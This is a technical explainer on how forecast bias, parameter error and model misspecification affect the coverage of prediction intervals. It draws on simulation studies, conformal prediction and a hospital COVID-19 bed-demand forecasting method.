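A skewed outcome can put most misses on one side of the interval even when the point forecast is unbiased. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution, and a forecaster who knows the true mean and standard deviation puts a symmetric normal interval around the mean. The nominal 80% interval covers 89.8% of waiting times, and every miss falls above it. In the earlier sales example, by contrast, the misses were balanced even though the point forecast was below the mean. Checking the point forecast for bias therefore requires the average error, because the misses only show whether the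 interval's limits are in the right place.

### Why bootstrapping and more data do not help

Suppose a new clinic opens nearby and the hospital's mean daily arrivals fall from 57 to 50. The planner's records all predate the clinic, so the fitted mean is about 57. A bootstrap draws both its artificial data and its artificial outcomes from the fitted model, so the simulated forecast errors average zero. More repetitions would not reveal the bias, because the simulation never uses the new mean of 50.

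Calibration still corrects for parameter error. With ten days of records and a bias of one standard deviation, the nominal 80% plug-in interval covers about 57% of outcomes and the calibrated interval about 63%. The difference between them is roughly the same as without bias, but both are far below 80%. As the planner adds older records, both coverage rates approach 60%. The calibrated interval loses coverage because more data make it narrower without shifting it to correct the bias.

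The same happens if the model has the wrong form, such as a constant mean for arrivals that are growing. Lee and Scholtes (2013) note in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* that model-based bootstrap intervals then do not reach nominal coverage even with unlimited data.

When the bias is fixed, more data reduce the coverage of a confidence interval for the mean but have little effect on the coverage of a prediction interval. If an estimate of mean daily arrivals is 0.7 too high on average, the bias is half a standard error with 25 days of records, one standard error with 100, and two with 400. Coverage of the 80% confidence interval falls from 74.5% to 60.0% and then to 23.6%. Coverage of the 80% prediction interval for a single day stays at about 79.8%, because the bias remains a tenth of the daily standard deviation.

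Machine-learning methods that measure uncertainty by refitting a model can also miss bias. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with a deep ensemble, a group of neural networks trained separately on the same data. They generated data from a curve that was hard to learn on the left, where there was almost no noise, and easy to learn on the right. On the left, the networks all smoothed over the curve in much the same way. Because their forecasts were similar, the estimated model uncertainty was low even though the forecasts were wrong.

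In that example the bias did show up in the estimated noise variance, because each network estimated that variance from its own errors, which included the systematic part. The ensemble therefore estimated substantial noise where there was almost none. Jiménez and colleagues regard this as a failure because it misidentifies the source of the uncertainty. However, the mistake improves coverage because it widens the intervals.

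### Right coverage from intervals that are too wide

Forecasters often set the width of their intervals from the root mean square error of past forecasts. If those forecasts had a constant bias of b standard deviations, the mean square error is σ² + b²σ² and its root is σ√(1 + b²), so the bias widens the interval. The next table shows the coverage of these wider intervals when they are still centred on the biased forecast.

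| Bias b | Width compared with a recentred interval | Coverage of 80% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Misses of the 80% interval, below and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | same | 80.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% and 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 12% wider | 79.8% | 90.0% | 17.5% and 2.7% |
| 1 | 41% wider | 78.9% | 90.7% | 20.8% and 0.2% |
| 2 | 124% wider | 80.7% | 95.3% | 19.3% and 0.0% |

The 80% intervals stay within about a point of nominal coverage even when the bias b is two standard deviations. For small b, widening the interval by a factor of √(1 + b²), or about 1 + b²/2, adds b²zφ(z) to coverage, the same amount that the bias removes. For larger b the cancellation is only approximate, and the 90% interval begins to cover too much.

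Almost all the misses still fall on one side of the interval. With a forecast of 57 and a true mean of 50, the 80% interval becomes 44.3 to 69.7. Arrivals exceed the upper limit on about one day in 400 rather than the intended one in ten, so a hospital that staffs for the upper limit pays for many idle shifts. If the forecast is 43, the interval is 30.3 to 55.7, and the same rule leaves the hospital short-staffed on 21% of days. The coverage rate is 78.9% in both cases.

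The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) includes intervals of this kind, as symmetric bands around its policymakers' median projections. Each band extends either side of the median by the root mean square error of forecasts made over the previous 20 years by various government and private forecasters. In June 2025 this was 1.7 percentage points for growth in the current year. The Federal Reserve gives such a range a probability of about 70%, provided that uncertainty is similar to the past and the risks are "broadly balanced". If errors are normal, a band of one root mean square error either side covers 68% of outcomes when there is no bias and 65% when the bias is one standard deviation of the errors. A few decades of annual forecasts would be too few for a coverage check to detect this difference. The Federal Reserve separately asks its policymakers whether they think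 the risks are weighted to the upside or downside, which the symmetric band can't show.

Conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from errors on a separate calibration set, can hide bias in the same way. In its simplest form, the half-width of an 80% interval is roughly the 80th percentile of the absolute errors. Whatever the bias, this gives at least nominal coverage on average if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Bias-Aware Conformal Prediction for Metric-Based Imaging Pipelines* (Cheung, Netherton and colleagues, 2024) proves that a constant bias can lengthen the interval by up to twice the size of the bias. In the arrivals example, a bias of 7 lengthens the 80% interval by about 8, compared with the maximum of 14.

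### Biases that change sign

So far the bias has been constant, and anyone who counted misses above and below would have found it. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, give an example in which that check fails too. They simulated 10,000 occasions. On each, they drew a mean μ from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. Several invented forecasters knew μ but used it differently:

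- The ideal forecaster issues the true distribution.
- The "unfocused" forecaster issues an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy of it, which a coin toss shifts up or down by one standard deviation.
- Hamill's forecaster, based on an example that Hamill published in 2001, picks at random from three options: a forecast half a standard deviation too high, one half a standard deviation too low, or one with the right centre and a standard deviation of 1.3.

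| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 |

Coverage at these two levels does not distinguish the forecasters. Gneiting and colleagues also checked the other levels. For each occasion they computed u, the probability the forecast gave to values no higher than the outcome, as in the calibration steps above. A histogram of these values should be flat, and a constant bias would tilt it into a triangle. The histogram was essentially flat for all the forecasters.

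The bias formula explains why Hamill's forecaster comes close to nominal coverage. A 90% interval whose centre is off by half a standard deviation covers 85.8% of outcomes, and the over-wide interval with the right centre covers 96.7%. The forecaster issues the off-centre kind two-thirds of the time, so average coverage is 89.4%. The high and low forecasts are equally common, so outcomes also fall above and below the intervals equally often.

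The unfocused forecaster is exactly calibrated. When the coin toss shifts the copy upwards, the upper limit of an 80% interval is μ + x, where ½Φ(x) + ½Φ(x − 1) = 0.9. This gives x = 1.94, and the outcome falls below the limit with probability Φ(x), or 97.4%. When the copy shifts downwards, the whole forecast moves down by one, so the upper limit is μ + x − 1 and the probability is Φ(x − 1), or 82.6%. These two probabilities average 90% by the definition of x. Each 80% interval also has an 80% chance of containing the outcome, whichever way the coin lands. Each is half a standard deviation off centre and 12% too wide, with 17.4% of outcomes beyond one limit and 2.6% beyond the other, and which limit has more outcomes beyond it depends on the coin toss.

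A forecaster whose bias changes sign fails these checks unless something also widens the intervals. Gneiting and colleagues include a forecaster who randomly shifts the true distribution up or down by one standard deviation without changing its spread. By the formula, this forecaster's 80% intervals cover 60% of outcomes. A forecaster who sets interval widths from past errors gets the extra width automatically.

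Gneiting and colleagues call their forecasters caricatures, but add that biases that depend on circumstances are common in practice. A hospital model that ignores the seasons might forecast too many arrivals every summer and too few every winter. Finding such a bias requires the tests of conditional coverage discussed later. Comparing interval widths can also help if a better forecaster is available. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals were about a tenth narrower than the other two forecasters', with almost the same coverage.

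### Recentring on past errors

If the bias is constant, the forecaster can estimate it from past forecasts and subtract it. Let D be forecast minus outcome, and suppose the forecaster has k past values of D, each with mean bσ and variance σ². Their average, D̄, also has mean bσ, so the corrected forecast, Ŷ − D̄, is right on average. D̄ has a variance of σ²/k if the errors are independent. The variance of the new forecast error is therefore

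σ²(1 + 1/k),

compared with a mean square error of σ²(1 + b²) before the correction. Recentring reduces the mean square error when b² is greater than 1/k, which means a bias above 0.2 standard deviations with 25 past forecasts and above 0.1 with 100.

When the forecast is unbiased, recentring only adds error. With 25 past forecasts, it lowers an 80% interval's coverage by 0.9 percentage points if the forecaster leaves the width at ±1.28σ. Correlated errors can increase this loss. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation decays geometrically at longer gaps, the variance of D̄ roughly triples. For an outcome so far ahead that its error is uncorrelated with the past ones, recentring from 25 forecasts is then worthwhile only if the bias exceeds about 0.34 standard deviations. For the next forecast, the threshold stays just under 0.2, because the new error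 is correlated with the recent errors in D̄ and subtracting D̄ removes a little of it.

The forecaster usually has to estimate σ too. Past forecast errors now play the part that daily arrivals played in the last section, and the same t distribution gives an exact interval if the errors are independent and normal:

Ŷ − D̄ ± t·s√(1 + 1/k),

where s is the standard deviation of the past errors around their own average, and t is the 90th percentile of the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom for an 80% interval. Suppose the planner's last 25 forecasts were too high by 6 on average, with s = 7, and tomorrow's forecast is 57. The recentred interval is 51 ± 9.4, or 41.6 to 60.4. Using the standard deviation here, and not the root mean square error, keeps the bias from counting twice.

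Lee and Scholtes prove a more general result for intervals built from the errors of a rolling-origin evaluation. The average error recentres the interval, and the standard deviation of the errors sets its width. If the bias fluctuates, recentring corrects its constant part, and the fluctuations widen the interval. With normal errors, average coverage approaches the nominal level as the record grows, whatever forecasting method produced the errors. Using percentiles of the signed errors instead removes the normality assumption. In one of their simulations, described in the next section, recentring raised the coverage of 80% intervals from 59% to 79%.

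The theorem assumes a stationary process, one whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. It also requires the method to make each forecast from a window of fixed length. With an expanding window, early forecasts contain more parameter error than later ones, so the old errors do not represent the new one. Even under these conditions, the theorem guarantees only average coverage. A model that forecasts too high in summer and too low in winter by the same amount has an average error of zero, so recentring on that average corrects neither bias.

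Cheung and colleagues tested a version of the percentile approach on medical scans. They simulated CT scans from a small number of X-ray images, for 40 patients, and built 90% intervals for measurements from the reconstructions. The reconstructions overestimated the volume of the right lung by about 87 cm³. For each patient, the researchers took a starting interval from the spread of ten reconstructions and adjusted its limits using the errors for other patients. Moving both limits by the same amount gave intervals that averaged 304 cm³ in length and covered 92.5% of outcomes. When they calibrated each limit separately, the average length fell to 200 cm³ and coverage was 90.4%. For heart volume, where the bias was under 2 cm³, separate calibration lengthened the intervals from 303 to 450 cm³. With separate calibration, each limit depends on the most extreme 5% of errors on its own side, and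 a small calibration set has few of these.

Separate calibration is therefore a poor choice without some evidence that the forecast is biased. In the benchmark experiments of *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares* (2026), it produced longer intervals in about 69% of cases and did not improve coverage in the worst-covered regions of the data. According to the theory in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026), it is preferable when the underlying regression is biased, because the expected length then comes closer to the ideal.

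### When the bias changes

Recentring assumes that the next forecast will have the same bias as the past ones. If the old bias was b₁ and the new one is b₂, the recentred interval is off by b₂ − b₁. Ignoring estimation error, the correction helps only if the new bias has the same sign as the old one and is more than half as large. Suppose the forecasts used to be one standard deviation too high. If the bias has since disappeared, recentring cuts the coverage of an 80% interval from 80% to 60%. If the forecasts are now one standard deviation too low, it cuts coverage from 60% to 24%. With a shorter window of past errors, the correction would adapt sooner, but the smaller k would make D̄ less precise.

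This can happen with population forecasts. Rayer, Smith and Tayman (2009), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals for County Population Forecasts*, applied simple trend methods to census data for 2,482 US counties and compared the forecasts with later censuses. The typical size of the errors was fairly stable, but their average direction changed. Ten-year forecasts were 9.5% too low on average for 1980, 4.0% too high for 1990 and 3.5% too low for 2000. Raising the 1990 forecasts to correct for the 1980 error would have increased the average overestimate from 4.0% to more than 13%. Rayer and colleagues therefore used past errors to set the width of their intervals and did not try to predict the bias. They cite a similar pattern in earlier work by Smith and Sincich on US states.

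Economists at the Reserve Bank of Australia also centred their intervals on the forecast in *Estimates of Uncertainty around the RBA's Forecasts* (2012), even though one of their series showed clear bias. Three quarters after a forecast, unemployment had averaged 0.3 percentage points below the prediction, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.004). Much of the gap came from rises in unemployment that were predicted during financial crises and a global slowdown but did not happen. The economists reasoned that past bias is either random, in which case it will not recur, or systematic, in which case forecasters will notice and correct it.

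The second half of that argument depends on how fast forecasters learn. The same paper notes that forecasters in many rich countries persistently underestimated inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, then overestimated it in the 1980s and 1990s. Recentring would have helped for most of those four decades but done harm around the time the bias changed direction. A hospital that issues a forecast every day can measure a steady bias from a few months of records, so it has a stronger case for correcting that bias than a central bank with 19 years of quarterly forecasts and a handful of crises.

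## Simulation experiments in which the truth is known

The formulas so far apply to simple cases, such as a forecast from the mean of ten days of arrivals. For more complicated methods, statisticians usually measure coverage by simulation. They choose a process, generate artificial data from it and count how often the intervals contain the outcome.

A tester could check the earlier coverage figure of 74.7% for the planner's plug-in interval by simulating arrivals with a true mean of 50 and a true standard deviation of 7. The tester would draw ten days of arrivals, compute the nominal 80% interval, then draw an eleventh day and record whether that day's arrivals fall inside the interval. After 10,000 repetitions, the coverage rate would have a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points. A hospital would need 27 years to observe as many daily outcomes, and its arrivals would be unlikely to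 follow the same distribution for that long.

Three of the studies below use 1,000 repetitions, which gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points when coverage is 95%. Estimated differences between methods are often more precise, because the tester applies every method to the same artificial data. If two intervals have the same centre, the wider one contains every outcome that the narrower one does. If they cover 94% and 91% of outcomes, the 3-point difference has a standard error of about 0.5 points, compared with 1.2 if each method had its own data.

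A tester who knows the true process also doesn't need to simulate the eleventh day. For each artificial data set, the tester can calculate the exact probability that the interval contains the next outcome, then average these probabilities. With ten days of arrivals and the exact 80% interval, the probabilities have a standard deviation of roughly 10 points across data sets, so their average over 1,000 data sets has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Counting how many intervals contain a simulated outcome gives a standard error of 1.3 points. The individual probabilities also show how often coverage falls well below nominal, which is rarely possible to learn from real records because there is usually only one outcome to compare with each interval.

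A simulation's precision applies only to the process it simulates. If the tester draws arrivals from a normal distribution, even a million repetitions cannot show how the intervals would perform in a flu outbreak. Testers therefore vary the process as well as the sample size, and some deliberately fit the wrong model.

### Plug-in intervals when the model is right

Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Small Area Causal Inference*, simulated a population divided into many small groups, or areas, and estimated the average effect of a treatment in each. They sampled 20 people per area and fitted the same kind of model that had generated the data. Their 95% intervals extended 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, with the standard error computed as if the fitted parameters were the true values.

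Over 1,000 runs, average coverage was 93.5% with 50 areas, 94.2% with 100 and 94.7% with 200. The shortfall from the nominal 95% was 1.5, 0.8 and 0.3 points, so it roughly halved each time the number of areas doubled. This is the 1/n pattern from the mathematical results. The number of areas replaces n here because the method estimates its shared parameters from all the areas together.

A simpler method that used only each area's own data did much worse in small samples. In a design with areas of different sizes, its nominal 95% intervals had coverage of 85.8% with 10 people per area, 91.6% with 20, 93.5% with 40 and 94.4% with 80. The method that pooled information had coverage of 93.9% with 10 people per area.

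In *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, Rivera (2026) compared plug-in and bootstrap intervals. Gaussian process regression estimates a surface, such as temperature across a region, from noisy measurements at scattered points. It uses a covariance function, which describes how closely the values at two points are related given the distance between them. Rivera generated surfaces on a square, measured each at 36, 49 or 100 points and predicted its height at three other points. The variance of the measurement noise was a tenth of the surface's variance.

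The plug-in interval used a variance calculated from the fitted parameters. For the bootstrap interval, Rivera generated 300 artificial data sets from the fitted model, re-estimated the parameters each time and measured how much the prediction changed. Rivera then added the variance of these changes to the plug-in variance. Another version added the variance of the changes twice, because parameter error also tends to make the plug-in variance too small.

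When the fitted covariance function had the right form, the 95% plug-in intervals on a regular grid covered the true value 91–92% of the time with 36 measurements and 94–95% with 100. The respective figures were 93–94% and 95–96% for the bootstrap intervals, and 94–96% and 96% with the doubled correction. The bootstrap therefore made up most of the shortfall in the small samples. The plug-in intervals needed little correction once there were 100 measurements.

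### Predicting events in a clinical trial

Parameter error matters more when forecasting a total for a large group, as the earlier example of product failures showed. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials* (Ratti, Perlino and colleagues, 2026) studies a medical version of this problem. Partway through a trial, the organisers want to know how many more patients will relapse, die or have another event of interest by a planned analysis date, because too few events would leave the analysis with less information than planned.

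Each simulated trial had 1,000 patients, who joined over three years. Times to an event followed a Weibull distribution, and some patients dropped out. The researchers varied the treatment effect, the dropout rate, the link between joining date and dropout, and the time of the interim analysis, which came one, three or five years after recruitment closed. They predicted events over the first year and the first four years after the interim analysis. This gave 72 combinations, each with 1,000 simulated trials and 1,000 bootstrap samples per trial.

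The bootstrap intervals came from a version of the direct bootstrap described earlier. Each artificial data set had new event and dropout times for every patient but kept the original lengths of follow-up. The researchers refitted the models to each data set and calculated an event probability for each patient who was still at risk in the original data. Each set of probabilities gave a distribution of the future count, and the direct bootstrap averages these distributions.

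The plug-in interval was based on the distribution implied by the original estimates, without refitting. Ratti and colleagues measured coverage by calculating each interval's exact probability of containing the count, as described above, and averaging these probabilities over the trials.

The bootstrap intervals reached or exceeded 95% coverage in every combination. The plug-in intervals always covered less, and for four-year predictions they stayed below 95% even when the interim analysis came late. The direct bootstrap worked well here, as the theory for future failures predicts, although it had barely improved the planner's interval based on ten days of arrivals.

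In one of the simulated settings, about 430 patients had had an event by the interim analysis, and the true model implied about 66 more over the next year, or 181 over the next four years. If the event rate were constant and the forecaster had to estimate only its level, then by the earlier formula for failure counts, the 95% plug-in interval would cover about 93% of outcomes at one year and 90% at four. Coverage is lower at four years because error in the estimated rate makes up a larger share of the total uncertainty. Estimating the Weibull distribution's shape as well would lower both figures.

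Part of the bootstrap's excess coverage probably comes from rounding. A count can only be a whole number, so an interval that includes both its limits usually contains slightly more than 95% of the distribution. For a count with a standard deviation of 7.5, this adds about 0.8 percentage points to the coverage on average.

Ratti and colleagues ran a second set of simulations, without dropout, to test more flexible models. They fitted the correct Weibull model, the generalized gamma model and Royston–Parmar models, which use flexible curves called splines. Coverage was again close to 95% and usually above it, so the extra flexibility did little harm with 1,000 patients. But none of the fitted models was badly wrong, because the generalized gamma family includes the Weibull as a special case and splines can come very close to it.

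The researchers' application to a real leukaemia trial shows that prediction intervals can miss the observed count when the model's shape is wrong. By June 2017, 164 of 804 children had had an event, and 62 more did so over the next four years. Bootstrap intervals from the Weibull, log-logistic and log-normal models lay entirely above 62, while those from the generalized gamma and all nine Royston–Parmar models contained 62.

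Two standard measures of fit ranked the log-normal model differently. It came third of the 13 by BIC, which penalises extra parameters heavily, but eleventh by AIC, which penalises them less. This is a single trial with a single final count, so it cannot establish any model's coverage rate, but it does show that bootstrapping a simple model did not protect against a poor extrapolation.

### The cost of choosing a model automatically

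Forecasters often let software choose the model. If they then compute the prediction interval as if that model were given, they leave out another source of error, the choice of model.

Suppose a series changes each week by a fixed average amount, called the drift, plus independent normal noise with a known standard deviation σ. The forecaster has 50 past changes and predicts the level ten weeks ahead. Estimating the drift raises the variance of the forecast error from 10σ² to 10σ²(1 + 10/50). A plug-in interval omits this increase, so a nominal 80% interval contains the actual level only 75.8% of the time.

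If the software uses AIC to decide whether to include a drift, and σ is known, it includes one when the estimated drift is more than √2 standard errors from zero.

| True drift | Coverage when the forecaster knows which model is right | Coverage after automatic selection |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 80.0% | 77.7% |
| 1.5 standard errors | 75.8% | 73.4% |

Selection lowers coverage by more than two percentage points in both cases. When the true drift is zero, the software includes a drift term only if the estimate is, by chance, far from zero, which is when using it does the most harm. When there is a real drift, the software sometimes leaves it out, which biases the forecast.

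To measure this loss, a simulation has to repeat the selection for every artificial data set, and a bootstrap has to repeat it for every bootstrap sample. If the tester selects a model once and then only re-estimates its parameters, the results will leave out the error from selection.

### When the fitted model has the wrong form

Rivera's main experiment tested a different kind of mistake, in which the fitted model always assumed an extremely smooth surface but the true surface was sometimes rougher. In the severe case, the true surface was continuous but too jagged to have a well-defined slope anywhere. The predictions were still unbiased, so the experiment isolates how the wrong model affects the estimated variance and the size of the errors.

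The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals near the middle of the square when the measurements are on a regular grid. The last column shows Rivera's correction, explained below.

| True surface | Measurements | Plug-in | Bootstrap | Doubled bootstrap correction | Held-out correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As smooth as assumed | 36 | 91% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| As smooth as assumed | 100 | 94% | 95% | 96% | 99% |
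| Slightly rougher | 36 | 84% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Slightly rougher | 100 | 88% | 89% | 89% | 96% |
| Moderately rougher | 36 | 76% | 83% | 87% | 88% |
| Moderately rougher | 100 | 82% | 84% | 85% | 94% |
| Much rougher | 36 | 62% | 70% | 76% | 83% |
| Much rougher | 100 | 63% | 66% | 69% | 86% |

Bootstrapping helps when the model is wrong, but it helps less as the data accumulate. For the roughest surface, the doubled correction adds 14 points of coverage with 36 measurements and 6 with 100. The bootstrap widens the interval to allow for parameter error, which shrinks with more data. But Rivera proves that the extra prediction error from assuming the wrong smoothness approaches a positive constant as measurements fill the square, so more data does not eliminate it.

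The plug-in variance is too small because the model cannot represent the surface's short-range bumps. Fitting counts some of them as measurement noise and makes the modelled surface smoother than the true one. For the roughest surface with 100 measurements, the true error variance near the middle was about 4.3 times the plug-in estimate.

Coverage also depended on location. With 36 measurements of the roughest surface, coverage of the plug-in intervals was 62% near the middle, 67% near a corner and 75% near an edge. The fitted model already gave wider intervals near the boundary, which partly compensated for the model's inaccuracy. The pattern was less clear when Rivera spread the measurements irregularly, but coverage near the middle was again only 63–66% for the roughest surface.

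These intervals were for the surface itself, not for a new noisy measurement of it, so their coverage rates are lower than they would be for many practical forecasts. For the roughest surface with 100 measurements, a 95% plug-in interval for a new measurement near the middle would cover it about 82% of the time if the forecaster knew the noise variance, compared with 63% for the surface. Coverage is higher for a new measurement because the noise adds the same known amount to both the estimated and the true variance, which makes the relative error in the total smaller.

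### Correcting intervals with held-out errors

Rivera's correction uses errors on data that the model has not seen. The steps are:

1. Divide the measurements at random into five groups.
2. Refit the model without one group and predict the measurements in it. Repeat for each group, and repeat the whole division 20 times.
3. At each measured point, compare the average squared error, after subtracting an estimate of the noise variance, with the average variance that the model predicted.
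4. Smooth these ratios across the square and multiply the plug-in variance by the result. If the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, use a t distribution to widen the interval further.

The correction added the most coverage for the roughest surface. With 100 measurements on the grid, coverage near the middle rose from 63% to 86%, still well below the nominal level. For the moderately rougher surface, it rose from 82% to 94%.

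The drawback is that the intervals are wider when the original model was right. With 100 measurements and the correct smoothness, the corrected intervals near the middle had 99% coverage and were 55% longer than those from the doubled bootstrap correction. One reason is that each held-out prediction uses only four-fifths of the data, so its errors tend to be larger than those of the final model. Rivera argues that the extra width is usually worth accepting because real covariance models are rarely exactly right. That argument is reasonable for a forecaster with serious doubts about smoothness, but weaker for one whose model has already performed well on separate test data.

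Lee and Scholtes simulated biased forecasts, and recentring on past out-of-sample errors raised the coverage of 80% intervals from 59% to 79%. By the earlier formula, a constant bias of just over one standard deviation would lower coverage to 59%. Rivera's method would not remove a bias like this. Its correction uses squared errors, which have no sign, so it could widen the interval but not move it.

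### When bootstrap intervals cover less

The bootstrap does not perform best in every comparison. In *pintervals*, Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026) present software for building intervals around any set of point forecasts. They tested it on voter turnout in US counties in the 2016 presidential election, using forecasts from a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They randomly split the counties in half, used the errors in one half to set the width of 90% intervals, and measured coverage in the other.

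In one split, intervals that assumed normal errors covered 91.1% of the roughly 1,550 test counties and bootstrap intervals covered 90.7%, a difference of six counties. Over repeated splits, the bootstrap intervals covered slightly less than 90% on average, and the intervals that assumed a particular error distribution covered slightly more.

The outcomes were real and fixed, and only the split changed, so this is not a simulation with a known truth. Repeating the split shows how the methods perform on these counties but not how they would perform in another election.

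The software's "bootstrap" is also the simpler procedure mentioned earlier, which adds randomly drawn past errors to the forecasts without refitting the model. The forecasts were out-of-sample, so their errors already included the effects of parameter error and a wrong model. Randahl and colleagues note that drawing from a finite set of errors tends to understate their spread. With about 1,550 errors, that should lower the coverage of a 90% interval by only about 0.1 percentage points. The normal intervals' slight excess coverage could come from heavy-tailed errors. If errors follow a logistic distribution, a 90% normal interval with the right standard deviation covers 90.4% of outcomes.

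Li and colleagues found a larger difference when they tested an earlier method for estimating treatment effects in small areas. They compared standard errors calculated from a formula, using the fitted parameters, with those from a bootstrap. The two were close on average, but the bootstrap intervals were slightly shorter, and their coverage was 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points lower in the settings selected for this check.

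The bootstrap's lower coverage seems unlikely to be an improvement, because the plug-in intervals probably didn't cover too much to begin with. In the main simulations with equal sample sizes and random treatment, the method's 95% plug-in intervals had coverage of 95.0–95.8%. A similar drop from those levels would leave the bootstrap intervals at roughly 92–94%. Both intervals used the same normal multiplier of 1.96, so the bootstrap could improve coverage only by giving a better standard error.

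The four studies use the two terms for quite different calculations:

| Study | Quantity the interval should contain | Plug-in or nearest equivalent | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratti and colleagues | Number of future events in a trial | Distribution of the count from the fitted parameters | Average of the distributions from refitted models |
| Rivera | Height of a surface, without measurement noise | Variance from the fitted parameters | Plug-in variance plus an allowance for parameter error |
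| Li and colleagues | Average treatment effect in an area | Standard error from a formula with fitted parameters | Standard error estimated by bootstrapping |
| Randahl and colleagues | Turnout in a county outside the calibration half | Assumed error distribution, with its spread estimated from held-out errors | Random draws from held-out errors, without refitting |

Of these, the clinical-trial study comes closest to testing the comparison described at the start, because it predicts a future outcome and its two intervals differ only in whether they allow for parameter error. The turnout result mainly compares two ways of describing the same held-out errors, and the small-area result compares two estimates of a standard error. Neither result contradicts the finding that refitting the model improves coverage when parameter error is large.

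## A hospital study that compared both intervals under three assumptions

In *The development and deployment of a model*, published in *Health Care Management Science*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared plug-in and bootstrap intervals for one hospital's COVID-19 patients. Unlike the simulations above, theirs report coverage for both intervals when the forecast is assumed to be perfect, unbiased or biased. The tables don't show how much bias lowers coverage, because the simulated bias was tiny and the intervals tested on it allowed for it.

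The work began in the summer of 2020 at a large academic hospital in California that had restarted planned surgery after the first wave of COVID-19. Its leaders wanted about two weeks' warning if a second wave might force them to cancel operations, but epidemiologists published forecasts for the county, not for single hospitals. Yang and colleagues built DICE (Demand Intervals from Consistent Estimators), which turns a county forecast into prediction intervals for the hospital's acute care beds and its intensive care unit (ICU). It needs only the county forecasts, the county's past patient counts and the hospital's own counts.

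### From a county forecast to a plug-in interval

DICE models Nᵢ, the number of COVID-19 patients in the county's hospitals on day i, as a Poisson variable with mean λᵢ. The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events, and its variance equals its mean. λᵢ can change in any way from day to day, because epidemics surge and fade. The hospital's expected share of these patients stays fixed, at p for acute care and q for the ICU, so its acute count is a Poisson variable with mean pλᵢ.

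Random variation is larger relative to the mean for the hospital than for the county. If the county expects 100 patients, the standard deviation is 10, or 10% of the mean. A hospital that receives 5% of them expects 5 patients, with a standard deviation of 2.2, or 45% of the mean.

In the perfect model, the county forecast F equals λ, so the forecaster only has to estimate the share. The estimate p̂ is the hospital's total acute count divided by the county's total count, both summed over all past days. Suppose the county had 4,000 patients over 40 days and the hospital's acute count totaled 800. Then p̂ is 0.2, and a county forecast of 100 implies 20 acute patients at the hospital.

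For an 80% interval, the lower limit is the largest whole number with no more than 10% of the distribution below it, and the upper limit is the smallest with no more than 10% above it. For a Poisson mean of 20, these limits are 14 and 26. This is a plug-in interval because it treats p̂ as the true share.

### How the bootstrap moves each limit

The bootstrap interval widens the plug-in interval by a whole number of beds at each end. For the perfect model, the steps are:

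1. For each past day, simulate a county count from a Poisson distribution whose mean is that day's forecast.
2. Divide each simulated count at random between the hospital's acute beds, its ICU and the rest of the county, using the estimated shares.
3. Re-estimate the shares from the simulated data and recompute both limits for the day to be predicted.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times (the researchers used 1,000).
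5. Find the smallest whole number z such that the recomputed lower limit is at most z beds above the original one in at least 95% of the repetitions. Lower the original limit by z, but not below zero. Raise the upper limit in the same way.

The reasoning is that the estimated share should exceed the true share about as often, and by about as much, as the re-estimated shares exceed the estimated one. After the shift, the forecaster can be about 95% confident that no more than 10% of outcomes will fall below the lower limit. A separate 95% confidence level applies to the upper limit. Achieving coverage with a stated confidence is a stricter aim than achieving correct coverage on average, which Beran's calibration is designed to do.

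In the example with 20 expected patients, the re-estimated mean has a standard deviation of 0.63. The lower limit rises from 14 to 15 when that mean passes 20.1. It rises to 16 only when the mean exceeds 21.3, which happens in about 2% of repetitions, so z is 1. Both limits move outward by one bed, and the bootstrap interval is 13 to 27.

The correction is a whole number of beds, so it does not shrink smoothly as data accumulate. With 400 days of records instead of 40, the recomputed lower limit would still be 15 in about a quarter of repetitions, and the correction would still be one bed at each end. It disappears only when fewer than 5% of repetitions change the limit.

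The method also fails if the hospital has not yet had any ICU patients. The estimated share is then zero, so every simulated ICU count is zero and both intervals run from 0 to 0, whatever the county forecast is. Tian and colleagues warn that the same problem arises when a forecaster estimates a binomial probability from a record with no events.

### Allowing for errors in the county forecast

The other two models assume that the county forecast is wrong by a random factor. The true mean is λᵢ = FᵢΓᵢ, so Γ = 1.1 means that the forecast should have been 10% higher. The logarithm of this factor, Yᵢ, is normally distributed, which makes Γ lognormal and keeps it positive. A forecast that was too low yesterday is likely to be too low today, so each log error depends on the one before:

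Yᵢ₊₁ = ρYᵢ + Zᵢ₊₁,

where the Z terms are independent normal variables with mean μ and variance σ². In the long run, Y has mean μ/(1 − ρ) and variance σ²/(1 − ρ²).

The unbiased model requires the ratio of outcome to forecast, N/F, to average 1. The biased model drops this requirement and estimates the average ratio from past data. To fit the models, Yang and colleagues match up to three averages over past days to their expected values:

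- The average of N/F estimates the mean of Γ. Only the biased model uses it, because the unbiased model sets this mean to 1.
- The average of (N² − N)/F² estimates the mean of Γ², which depends on how widely the forecast errors vary. For a Poisson variable, N² − N has expected value λ², so subtracting N removes the effect of chance variation in the patient count.
- The average of NᵢNᵢ₋₁/(FᵢFᵢ₋₁) shows how strongly errors persist from one day to the next.

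These estimates need no model of how λ changes over time. Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the record grows, provided the county's expected count stays above some fixed positive level.

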